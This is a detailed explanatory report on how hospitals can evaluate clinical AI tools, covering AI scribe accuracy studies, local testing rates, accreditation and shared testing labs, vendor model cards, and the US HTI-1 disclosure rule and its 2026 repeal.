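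Two other randomised trials also suggest that scribes improve clinicians' well-being. Consultant360 reported that in one, led by Majid Afshar, clinicians became less exhausted but not significantly more fulfilled, and the quality of the notes stayed high. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* describes the other, in which clinicians tried two scribes in turn, had less burnout and spent less time writing notes.

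Weaker study designs tend to produce larger time savings. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found a 69.1% cut in documentation time in simulated visits, about seven times the better result at UCLA. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days, but it had no control group. RheumNow reports that time savings were modest when researchers compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 colleagues who did not use one. Even the pooled evidence on documentation time is of low certainty, according to the meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*.

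McLeod's 90-day pilot has the same weakness. Median time in notes fell from 2.8 to 2.0 minutes per appointment, and after-hours work fell from 5.6 to 3.6 hours every four weeks, although the second change narrowly missed statistical significance. Frost and colleagues had no control group and analysed 23 of the 49 clinicians who started, leaving out light users. They also projected $2,629 in extra revenue per clinician per month. Only $379 came from billing for more complex visits. The rest depended on an 8.5% rise in patient numbers, although McLeod's leaders had asked clinicians to use the time they saved to cut after-hours work. Clinicians who answered a survey rated the notes' accuracy at a median of 7.5 out of 10, but the researchers did not count errors. After the paper was submitted, its lead author was invited to join the vendor's advisory board.

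### Summaries and drafted messages

The same methods work for chart summaries, discharge summaries and replies to patients, except that the source is the record instead of a conversation. Clinicians can list the key facts from the chart and check whether the generated text contains them. Arnett, in the hospital-technology magazine *24x7*, describes a trial of software that rewrote cancer patients' CT reports in plain language. Median reading time fell from seven minutes to two and patients said they understood more, but radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the rewritten reports and clinically relevant omissions in 7%.

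For drafted replies, a buyer should also measure how many drafts clinicians use. In an 11-month pilot at Stanford that Arnett reports, 61 clinicians used drafts in about 13% of messages in children's clinics and 18% in obstetrics. They felt they saved about 1.2 minutes per message, and their burnout did not change. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use elsewhere, with edits to nearly every draft and inconsistent time savings when researchers measured them.

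### Whether clinician review makes detailed testing unnecessary

The 2024 results in the Ontario audit show that a procurement can approve products without requiring them to be accurate. Some people in the industry argue that errors in drafts matter little because a clinician reads every note before signing it. After the audit, the consultant Will Falk told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that it was no news that scribes from 2024 had invented things, and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". Falk is right that the 2024 results do not describe the products now on sale. The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, also stressed that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026).

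There is good evidence that review helps. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked speech-recognition notes. But in the dictation system that Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) studied in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents*, both professional transcriptionists and physicians corrected the notes. Hospitals that buy a scribe usually have only the physician to correct its notes. Clinicians do correct important details. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they often changed names, doses and test results.

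Other evidence suggests that clinicians miss many errors. Anderson and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians who edited AI-drafted replies to patients often failed to notice clinically relevant errors. Of the 960 drafts with editing data at Davis, doctors left 14.9% unchanged. Many of those may have needed no changes, since two-thirds of the drafts in the survey had no reported problem. Medical Economics (2026) argues that this reliability is the danger, because people stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. Omissions are the hardest errors to catch, since the remaining text still reads well and the doctor has to remember what is missing.

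Checking drafts carefully also uses up the time the scribe saves. In the simulations *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. If a pilot finds that doctors finish their notes much faster, the hospital should check that they are still reading the drafts.

The error rate of the drafts matters even when doctors review them well. Suppose a hospital produces 100,000 drafts a year and 5.3% contain a serious error, the rate at Davis. If doctors catch 90% of these errors, about 530 signed notes a year will still contain one. If they catch half, about 2,650 will. Halving the drafts' error rate would halve either number.

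No published research has yet measured the accuracy of scribe notes after clinicians edit them, Anderson told Federal Practitioner. A hospital can start to measure it by comparing a sample of signed notes with their recordings. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that scribes require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note, and Supply Ontario agreed to look into it. A doctor can click to confirm a note that still contains errors, so hospitals would still need to compare notes with recordings to check their accuracy.

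## Who can do the testing when a hospital cannot

Testing a sepsis score or an AI scribe properly takes analysts, clinicians' time and many patient records. Many hospitals are short of all three, so they have to trust the vendor or find someone else to do the testing. Several organisations now offer help, but most check how a hospital manages AI, and very few test the products.

### How many hospitals test their tools

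The American Hospital Association asked hospitals in its 2023 and 2024 surveys whether they tested their predictive models. MedTech Dive reported that, in 2023, 61% of hospitals using such models had checked accuracy on local data and 44% had checked for bias. The federal brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gave 2024 figures of 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. Most of the apparent increase comes from a different way of counting.

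The survey asked what share of a hospital's models had been evaluated on data from the hospital or its health system. The possible answers were "all", "most", "some", "few", "none" and "don't know". The lower pair of figures matches the hospitals that answered "all" or "most". The higher pair adds those that answered "some" or "few", so a hospital with 20 models is included even if it has tested only one.

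| Hospitals that had tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

The share of hospitals that tested any models barely changed. The share that tested most of their models rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Everson and colleagues calculated from the same 2024 survey that 65.6% of hospitals had tested most or all models for accuracy and 52.9% for bias. These figures probably differ from other estimates in part because they include hospitals whose models ran outside the EHR. They also found that 32.6% of hospitals did none of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) on most of their models.

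All these figures may overstate how much testing hospitals do. The survey had no questions about how large a test was or who ran it, so a quick look at 50 charts could count as much as a silent run of 10,000 encounters. Hospitals may also have reported more testing than they did, a limitation that MedTech Dive noted. In 2024, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" about accuracy and 21% about bias, although the form was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's IT.

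A newer but much smaller survey, UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), had similar results. Of the more than two dozen health systems surveyed, 92% said they evaluated outside vendors' tools before use. Their methods ranged from formal protocols to informal checks, and only 44% had a dedicated testing environment. UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, promotes its own testing platform.

The hospitals that lag in testing are mostly those with the fewest resources. The table shows the share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models in 2024.

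| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% |
| Uses the leading EHR vendor | 80% | 64% |
| Uses another EHR vendor | 52% | 45% |

Belonging to a system makes far more difference to whether a hospital tests its tools than size does. The share of independent hospitals testing for accuracy fell from 44% in 2023 to 41%, while the share among system members rose from 66% to 76%. A system can test a tool once for all its hospitals, which counts as a local test in the survey.

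In the 2023 figures, hospitals that built their own models tested more than those that only bought them. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that the researchers thought this was because building and testing need the same skills. They also found less testing among hospitals that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up than among those that predicted inpatients' risks. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists other possible reasons for skipping tests, including cost, a lack of financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires them.

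Everson and colleagues found that 28% of the hospitals that did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models were already using generative AI in their EHR.

### What a test costs

There are few published estimates of how much work this testing takes. Stanford Health Care, which already had a data-science team, spent 115 hours over eight to ten months auditing two models for fairness and reliability, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. That is less than three weeks' work for one person, so most of the delay probably came from waiting for data and colleagues. At the same rate, a hospital with 100 tools would need 5,750 hours, or about three full-time staff for a year, to check each one once.

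Overseeing AI tools costs more than a single test. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of health systems, technology companies and others, described a well-resourced hospital that was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. He did not name the hospital, and the figure does not show what a single test would cost. *Paying for clinical AI* argues that health systems should add the cost of validation, monitoring and oversight to the vendor's price when they compare products.

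Some hospitals have too few patients to test a tool on their own, even if they have the money. By the sample-size calculation, the invented hospital needed about 9,200 encounters. A rural hospital with 300 encounters a month would need more than two and a half years to collect that many, and by then the vendor may well have replaced the model. Ten such hospitals could collect them together in about three months.

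Independent practices are even less equipped to test AI tools. A family physician points out in *The AI purchase your practice cannot evaluate (and what to check)* (Chauhan, 2026) that these practices have no informatics committee or data team to review a vendor's claims. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 88% of physicians said validation by a trusted entity would make them more comfortable adopting AI.

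### Guidance and certification from the Joint Commission

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, published guidance with CHAI on the responsible use of AI. The guidance advises hospitals to set up a governance committee, ask vendors for validation and bias data, test tools on local patients and monitor them afterwards (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*).

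The hospital does this work and pays for it. Palmieri and colleagues note that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and suspect that many of these can only aspire to follow the guidance. Accreditation did not require following it when they wrote, but they expect it to influence how courts decide whether a hospital took reasonable care. A small hospital could therefore be held liable for skipping tests it could not afford, although a court might take its resources into account.

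CHAI followed in May 2026 with playbooks on AI governance. *Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) Launches In-Depth Governance Playbooks* (Pennic, 2026) says they should suit small clinics as well as academic centres. In June the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate, open even to organisations it does not accredit. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reported that the programme does not validate or certify individual products. Other hospitals therefore cannot tell from a certificate whether a particular sepsis alert works.

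### Accreditation schemes

URAC, which accredits healthcare organisations in fields such as telehealth, opened an AI accreditation programme in September 2025 with separate tracks for developers and users. Its president, Shawn Griffin, told Fierce Healthcare that URAC examines the quality of an organisation's programme, "not the commas or the coding in the tool". About ten organisations had signed contracts by the end of that year. URAC's *Health Care AI in 2026* lists Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx as the first to earn the accreditation. According to Griffin, organisations rarely seek accreditation until regulators require it, and regulators are reluctant to require something that few organisations have.

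The Consumer Technology Association, a trade body, published a standard for predictive health AI in the same month. It sets requirements for the testing itself, including basic and full deployment tests. But developers declare their own compliance without review by the association, and the standard does not cover generative AI.

Radiology has gone further, with the American College of Radiology (ACR) running ARCH-AI since 2024. The programme recognises facilities that attest to having an AI oversight group, an inventory of tools, local acceptance tests and monitoring. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, call it a cost-efficient way to demonstrate responsible practice, though two of the three work for the ACR. *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, in Radiology Business, gives an early count of 22 participating health systems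 with 965 facilities. The ACR says the first sites outside the United States gained recognition in 2026.

On 1 December 2026 the college launched a full accreditation programme, which Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) describes as an independent framework. *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026) reports that the programme will assess how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027. A buyer cannot yet use it to choose a supplier of radiology services, let alone a product.

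### Independent testing laboratories

In late 2023, CHAI's leaders called for a national network of "assurance labs" to test AI products, and they later spoke of about 30 labs. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that when about 80 people from member organisations met in October 2024, they were still asking who the customers would be, who would pay and how poorer hospitals would get the results. CHAI abandoned the network early in 2025. Its chief executive now says that hospitals were more interested in monitoring the tools they already had than in vetting new ones.

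CHAI turned instead to partnerships with private companies. The one closest to the original plan uses de-identified records from two medical schools, Icahn and Morehouse, to test heart-failure models from different vendors. BeeKeeper AI runs the models on the data in a secure environment. Most of the other partners sell software for managing AI inside a hospital.

The federal government supported the laboratories under President Biden but turned against CHAI under President Trump. In October 2025 two senior health officials accused CHAI of acting as a quasi-regulator, and its founding members Microsoft and Amazon left. According to one partner company, CHAI told its partners in February 2026 to stop describing themselves as certified.

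The American Heart Association has opened a smaller laboratory with the data company Dandelion Health to assess models that predict heart disease and related conditions such as diabetes. The developers pay for the assessment. Dandelion tests a model on de-identified records, and a panel of experts reviews the results. For a hospital that cannot run its own test, Dandelion can select records of patients who resemble the hospital's own. Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25* calls this "not exactly local validation", since the records come from other hospitals with their own equipment and practices. The laboratory has reported on at least one product, heart-failure software from the company Ultromics.

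Both laboratories concentrate on the heart and related conditions. A small hospital that wants an independent test of a sepsis alert or a scribe still has to rely mainly on published studies.

### Registries for imaging AI

A registry collects results from many hospitals after they have started using a tool. The ACR's registry, Assess-AI, receives each site's AI results, radiology report text, patient demographics and scan details. A language model extracts the finding from each report, for example whether the radiologist saw bleeding in the brain. The registry calculates how often the software and the radiologist agreed, and compares that rate with the rates at similar facilities.

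ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* lists participation fees of $1,500 to $12,500, depending on a hospital's numbers of radiologists and imaging locations, plus $500 for organisations new to the college's registries. That is much less than the cost of employing someone, though each site must also set up the data feeds. Early on, Radiology Business reported that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were preparing to join.

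Agreement is a weaker measure than accuracy. If the software and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the registry counts that as agreement. If the radiologist saw the software's answer before writing the report, they may agree because the software influenced the radiologist. The college acknowledges that the language model can also misread a report, so it calls the model's findings "surrogate ground truth".

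A registry mainly helps hospitals that already own a tool. Before a purchase, the college's online catalogue of cleared products may be more useful, because it now includes a calculator that predicts a product's errors from how common the disease is among the buyer's patients. The college is also a founding member of the Healthcare AI Challenge, in which radiologists grade models that draft reports, using images withheld from developers.

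### Pooling tests across hospitals and regions

Hospitals can also share the work, as the Greater Manchester trusts did when they tested chest X-ray software. In the United States, twelve health systems formed the Diagnostic AI Consortium with Aidoc, a vendor of imaging AI, in August 2026 to share evidence and lessons on governance, according to Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026). Its members may learn a good deal about running such tools, but a consortium that includes a vendor is poorly suited to finding out whether a competitor's product is better.

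Hospitals that pool their tests should still report each site's results separately, because a tool's accuracy can vary widely even within one health system.

### National schemes outside the United States

Some countries already assess products centrally. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the public body that advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, does part of this work. In 2023 it allowed the NHS to use nine AI products that outline organs for radiotherapy while researchers gathered more evidence. That year it also said that software for finding lung cancer on chest X-rays needed more research before the NHS paid for it.

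A central assessment can fail, and a poor one affects more doctors than a poor test run by a single hospital. When Ontario bought AI scribes, accuracy counted for only 4% of the marks, and the assessment affected doctors across the province.

### How far a shared test can replace a local one

Palmieri and colleagues compare the present system with the way hospitals hire doctors. A hospital does not examine every physician's competence from scratch, because a state agency has already licensed them, but no such agency exists for AI. Sharing audits could save a lot of time. If 1,000 hospitals each audited the same model at Stanford's rate of 57.5 hours per audit, they would spend 57,500 hours, while a single shared audit ten times as thorough would take 575. In practice, many of those hospitals would never do their own audit.

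One objection is that testers may depend on vendors for their income. The Heart Association's laboratory judges a model's accuracy and also estimates its financial value to future customers. Ultromics' *AHA AI Assessment Lab Report*, a press release, advertises up to $1.9 million in additional revenue for a health system over five years. That does not prove the assessment was biased, but it gives the vendors that pay the laboratory a figure to use in their marketing. Device makers also pay fees to the FDA, but they cannot take a rejected product to a competing US regulator. A private laboratory can reduce the problem by fixing its methods in advance and publishing every result, including unfavourable ones. Charging hospitals instead would remove the conflict, but would exclude many of those that most need help.

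Critics also fear that certification would favour large firms. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reported that Republican lawmakers complained in 2024 about the influence of Google and Microsoft in CHAI, and that Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups into joining. The worry is reasonable when incumbents write the rules. But the present arrangement also favours them, because a start-up has to satisfy each hospital's separate demands for evidence, while a hospital may accept a tool from its EHR company on trust. A start-up with a good product and no well-known customers has the most to gain from a public test, provided the fee is low.

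The strongest objection to central testing is that it cannot show how a tool will perform locally. No laboratory could have told a hospital which threshold to use for version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, because the right threshold differed so much between sites. But a laboratory could have warned buyers about the poor accuracy of version 1. Central tests can also compare competing products, which few buyers can do alone. A Yale study of six early-warning systems found large differences between them.

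A good shared test would also make a small hospital's own testing more manageable. In one month of silent running, the rural hospital with 300 encounters would see only about 12 sepsis cases, too few to measure sensitivity. But at the invented tool's alert rate, it would also get about 56 alerts, or roughly 43 to 69 allowing for chance. From these, the hospital could judge whether its nurses can cope with the workload, and a month is long enough to check whether laboratory results are reaching the model.

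## What vendors disclose about training data and performance

A hospital can learn a lot about a tool before testing it by asking how the vendor built it. This costs far less than a silent run, and it may be most of the checking that staff at a small hospital can manage. Vendors often answer with a model card, a standard summary of a model's purpose, training data, testing and limits.

### What a buyer needs to know

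- Training patients, with the hospitals and years they came from. A model that learned from teaching hospitals may do badly in a community emergency department, and old records, such as the ones behind version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, do not reflect later changes in treatment.
- The label, meaning what the developer counted as a case. The California Department of Justice (2026) describes a widely used program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less than equally sick white patients, and the program underestimated their needs. A buyer who knew the label could have suspected this without seeing the algorithm.
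- Excluded patients. Developers often drop short stays or incomplete records. The tool will still score such patients in use, but nobody knows how accurately.
- Inputs. A score suffers if the hospital records an input late. If the inputs include doctors' orders, the tool may be repeating what a doctor already suspects.
- Results for subgroups, with the number of cases in each, because a small group can hide a large failure.
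- Outside validation: where it took place, who ran it, how many patients it covered and how common the condition was among them.
- Funding. In 2020 the EHR company Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million after admitting that it took money from an opioid maker in return for influence over its prescribing alerts.
- The update plan. A new version can make earlier test results obsolete, including the hospital's own.

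### Comparing a model card with one hospital

The table shows an invented model card for the sepsis alert that the invented hospital ran silently. The right-hand column lists what the hospital would know about itself before any test.

| Item | Vendor's model card | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sites and dates | Four city teaching hospitals, 2016–2019 | Community hospital, 2026 |
| Median age | 54 | 71 |
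| Label | Billing code for sepsis | Sepsis-3 |
| Excluded patients | Those with sepsis within an hour of arrival | A quarter of sepsis cases |
| Inputs | Vital signs, laboratory results, age, antibiotic orders | Records all of them |
| Share with sepsis | 10% | 4% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 72% and 88% | Not yet known |
| PPV | 40% | Not yet known |
| Subgroup results | Age and sex | 30% of patients speak Spanish at home |
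| Outside validation | One hospital, 40 sepsis cases, sensitivity 70% | |
| Funding | The vendor | |
| Updates | Yearly, without notice | |

The mismatch in the share of patients with sepsis is the easiest to quantify. If the vendor's sensitivity and specificity held exactly, the tool would flag 288 of the hospital's 400 sepsis cases and 1,152 of its 9,600 other encounters. Only 288 of the 1,440 flags would be correct, a PPV of 20%, which is half the figure on the card.

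The vendor also excluded a type of case that makes up 100 of the hospital's 400. If the tool catches 72% of the other 300 (216 cases) but only 24 of these 100, it finds 240 of the 400, a sensitivity of 60%.

The age gap is a warning about false alarms, because Epic's version 2 raised them far more often among the oldest patients at Tufts. Since the tool uses antibiotics as an input, the hospital should ask how accurate it was before treatment began. The outside validation offers little reassurance, because with 40 cases a measured sensitivity of 70% is compatible with a true value from about 56% to 84%.

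The hospital can use these mismatches to decide what to request from the vendor, such as results for patients over 70 and for the excluded cases, and what to examine most closely in a silent run. None of them proves that the tool will fail.

### The American disclosure rule of 2025

ONC, the US health-IT office, runs a certification programme for record systems. It is voluntary, but National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products. ONC used this leverage in its HTI-1 rule, proposed in April 2023 and published in January 2024. Fox's *ONC inks final health IT certification rule* reports that ONC moved the rule's effective date to 11 March 2024 but, despite developers' concerns, did not extend the deadline for the decision-support requirements, which applied from 1 January 2025.

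HTI-1 covered "predictive decision support interventions", meaning technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce an output that supports decisions. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that the definition applied regardless of a tool's purpose or level of risk, so it could cover a low-risk scheduling score as well as a sepsis alert.

Developers had to provide 31 "source attributes" in plain language for each such tool they supplied as part of a certified product. ONC's *Decision support interventions* lists these attributes in nine groups. Developers could mark some as not available.

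| Group | Items | Of which could be "not available" |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and type of output | 4 | 0 |
| Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions | 4 | 0 |
| Uses to avoid and known risks | 2 | 0 |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | 0 |
| Steps taken to make the output fair | 2 | 0 |
| How outside validation was done | 4 | 4 |
| Accuracy, fairness and effect on outcomes | 5 | 3 |
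| Monitoring and results on local data | 4 | 2 |
| Updates and corrections | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 31 | 11 |

The 11 optional items included everything about outside validation. A developer that had tested its model only at the hospitals that supplied the training data could therefore comply, as long as it disclosed that it had no outside validation to report.

The list also had no separate item for the years of the training data, the definition of the label, the alert threshold or how common the condition was among test patients. Developers had to disclose whether a model used demographic details, social circumstances or health assessments as inputs, but not other inputs. The developer of a sepsis model could therefore have met the rule without mentioning that antibiotic orders raised the score.

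The rule mostly did not cover tools from other companies. If a hospital connected a third party's model to its record system, the system only had to include fields where staff could record the attributes. The hospital itself had to get the information from the vendor.

HTI-1 also required developers to analyse each tool they supplied for problems with validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, to take steps to reduce the risks, and to have policies for how they acquired and used data. They also had to keep the attributes and risk-management practices up to date.

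### The repeal

On 29 December 2025, less than a year after the requirements took effect, ONC proposed to abolish them in a rule called HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule removed only 14 and postponed decisions on the separate rules against information blocking. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule still removed the AI requirements, including the source attributes, the risk-management duty and the duty to keep both up to date.

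ONC published HTI-5 on 28 October 2026. The rule sets its effective date 60 days after publication, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from the government's audit office, gives the date as 28 December 2026. Three of the rule's amendments take effect on 1 January 2027 instead. The decision-support change does not appear to be one of them, since ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* tied it to the main effective date and Nonalgorithmic's blog post on the final rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), also gives 28 December. Hospitals should copy the cards they can see now, because from 28 December developers may delete them or stop updating them.

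Developers may keep providing cards voluntarily. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* points out that customer contracts and market demand can keep a feature in use after certification stops requiring it.

### The argument over who reads the cards

The government's main reason was that clinicians did not use the cards. In its proposal, which the California letter quotes, ONC wrote that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use them. It also said it had found no public evidence that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute.

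Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments opposed the removal, and that some argued ONC had misjudged who reads the cards. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) wrote that cards mainly serve the committees that evaluate AI for a health system, which then advise clinicians on how to use it. Procurement and safety teams need them for the same reason. AMIA added that physicians may not always open a card but are more likely to distrust a tool that has none.

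HTI-1's wording supports the commenters. It required access for "a limited set of identified users", so a hospital could comply by giving access to its AI committee and nobody on the wards. Low use at the bedside is therefore a poor measure of whether the requirement worked. The lack of public evidence is also weak proof that nobody read the cards, because hospitals and vendors would hold the records of who opened them.

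California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had evidence that hospitals want more transparency from vendors. In 2022 his office began an inquiry into how hospitals deal with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many said that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased, and that important information was behind "proprietary walls". Some had removed race from the data but had not checked whether this reduced bias. Bonta also cited a CHAI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The respondents were CHAI members, who probably care more about the subject than most.

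### Cost, benefit and overlap

ONC's second argument was that the expected benefits had not appeared. It found no published research showing that the cards had improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI. AMIA agreed that the evidence was insufficient, but argued that a requirement in use for less than a year should stay until somebody had studied it. AMIA also asked how ONC had searched for evidence and what it had monitored. Both sides are arguing without enough data, and the repeal makes that data harder to collect.

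The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, the present value of $108.1 million a year continuing indefinitely. That estimate covers every change in the rule, not just those affecting model cards. AMIA argued that developers had already paid to build the system and only had to pay to maintain it. It also warned that they could start charging for features that certification used to include, which would hurt small hospitals most.

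ONC's complaint about uneven treatment is stronger, because EHR developers had to give their customers access to details of their predictive tools, while technology companies selling similar tools without certified record systems did not. Bonta replied that certification influences the whole market even if ONC cannot regulate everyone in it. That may be true, but a certified company that discloses a weakness on its model card is still at a disadvantage to an uncertified rival that does not have to disclose the same one.

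The government also said that the safety of algorithms fell to the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. However, many risk scores never go through FDA review because their vendors treat them as exempt decision support. AMIA noted that the FDA's January 2026 guidance had narrowed the agency's oversight further. The nondiscrimination rule, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. The source attributes covered several of these, so the repeal leaves hospitals with the legal duty but no guaranteed source of the information.

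The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-system companies, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted some of its recommendations, but its statement did not mention model cards. Four months earlier, Olsen (2026) reported in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the healthcare sector wanted more help evaluating AI tools from HHS, ONC's parent department.

### How complete vendors' disclosures have been

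The best-known study of EHR models predates HTI-1. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compared Epic's documentation for 12 models with 220 items drawn from 15 reporting guidelines. The documentation for the median model covered 39% of the items that applied to it. No buyer needs all 220 items, and some matter more to researchers than to hospitals. Still, a hospital that relied on this documentation would have lacked much of what it needed to judge how well a model would perform on its own patients.

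Disclosures for FDA-cleared devices are less detailed. The FDA's public summaries rarely describe the patients in a device's tests, as the earlier figures on sample size and demographics showed. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 summaries out of 17 on their disclosure of details such as training data and accuracy. The average score was 3.3. Scores rose by less than one point after the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and Britain published principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021.

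*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined the public documents of 14 CE-marked radiology products. The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9% for transparency, with a median of 29.1%, and information about training data was among the main gaps. The share of CE-marked radiology products with peer-reviewed evidence has grown, from 36 of 100 in a 2020 study by van Leeuwen and colleagues to about two-thirds of 173 in a follow-up three years later. Much of that research measures accuracy on stored images, so it does not fill the gaps in what vendors disclose about how they built the products.

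The studies of FDA summaries and CE-marked products used public documents. Vendors may tell customers more under a confidentiality agreement, so a buyer should ask before concluding that the information does not exist.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires vendors to supply instructions that state a product's purpose, the patients it is meant for, its performance and its known risks. The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body's assessment. Vendors must train and test these systems on data that is relevant and sufficiently representative of the people they will be used on. The instructions must give the system's accuracy and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for specific groups and information about the training, validation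 and test data.

The phrase "where appropriate" lets vendors disclose little. The full technical file, which describes where the data came from and how the developer labelled it, goes to the notified body and the authorities, not the hospital. Buyers benefit from others having reviewed the file, but they cannot compare the data with their own patients.

These duties do not yet apply. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the start date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also postponed the start date for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as software that triages emergency patients, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A product already on sale when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A hospital that buys a CE-marked tool in 2027 may therefore never receive the new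 information unless it asks.

A scribe that only drafts notes will usually not count as high-risk, so these duties would not cover it even after 2028.

### General-purpose language models

Scribes and chart summarisers usually run on a language model that another company built, so their vendors may not know what data it was trained on. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to describe how it had built the training data, citing competition and safety. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers, 13 leading developers scored an average of 41 out of 100, and training data was one of the areas where they disclosed least.

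Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, though they have until 2 August 2027 for models released before that date. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main public datasets, the most heavily used web domains, and whether the developer used licensed data, users' data or synthetic data. A California law in force since January 2026 requires a similar but shorter summary from developers of generative AI.

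These summaries are of limited use to a hospital, which cannot tell from a list of web domains whether a scribe will understand a patient with a strong accent or record a dose correctly. The list may help to reveal contamination, in which a model has already seen the questions in a public medical test and scores better on them than it would on new ones. A hospital can avoid that risk by writing its own test consultations and keeping them private.

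Questions about the parts the scribe vendor controls are more useful. The vendor should be able to describe the recordings it used to tune its speech recognition, including their languages and specialties, and how it tested the drafts. It should also state which language model it uses, whether it will announce model changes, and whether it will train on the hospital's recordings.

### Trade secrecy

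Vendors have reasons to withhold some of this information. Assembling and cleaning hospital records is expensive, and a competitor could save time by copying a successful choice of inputs. Contracts with the hospitals that supplied the data may forbid the vendor to name them. Detailed results for very small groups could identify patients. People can also exploit some tools, such as software that looks for fraudulent bills, if they know how the tools work.

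These reasons justify withholding model weights, program code and patient records, none of which HTI-1 required vendors to disclose. They are much weaker for most of the 31 attributes. A rival cannot rebuild a sepsis model from learning that it excluded patients under 18, or that its developer tested it at one outside hospital. HTI-1 also required vendors only to let chosen staff at their customers see the attributes, not to publish them.

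A confidentiality agreement can protect sensitive details, such as the full list of inputs, while letting the buyer's analysts check them. But secrecy about results keeps useful information from the public, as in the veterans' scribe study, which could not name the vendors it compared. It would be reasonable for vendors to publish accuracy and subgroup results, and to share in confidence how they built the model.

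When disclosure is voluntary, a vendor that reports poor results for older patients may lose a sale to one that never checked. Buyers can reduce the incentive not to check by treating missing results as a risk that the vendor must explain or the hospital must test for. This rule is hard on start-ups that could not afford an outside study, so an offer to help with a local test should count in their favour.

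### Whether disclosure can replace testing

A model card can be truthful and still mislead a buyer. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model was much less accurate at Michigan than in Epic's analysis, but the Michigan study had different patients and used a different definition of sepsis. A leader of that study did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

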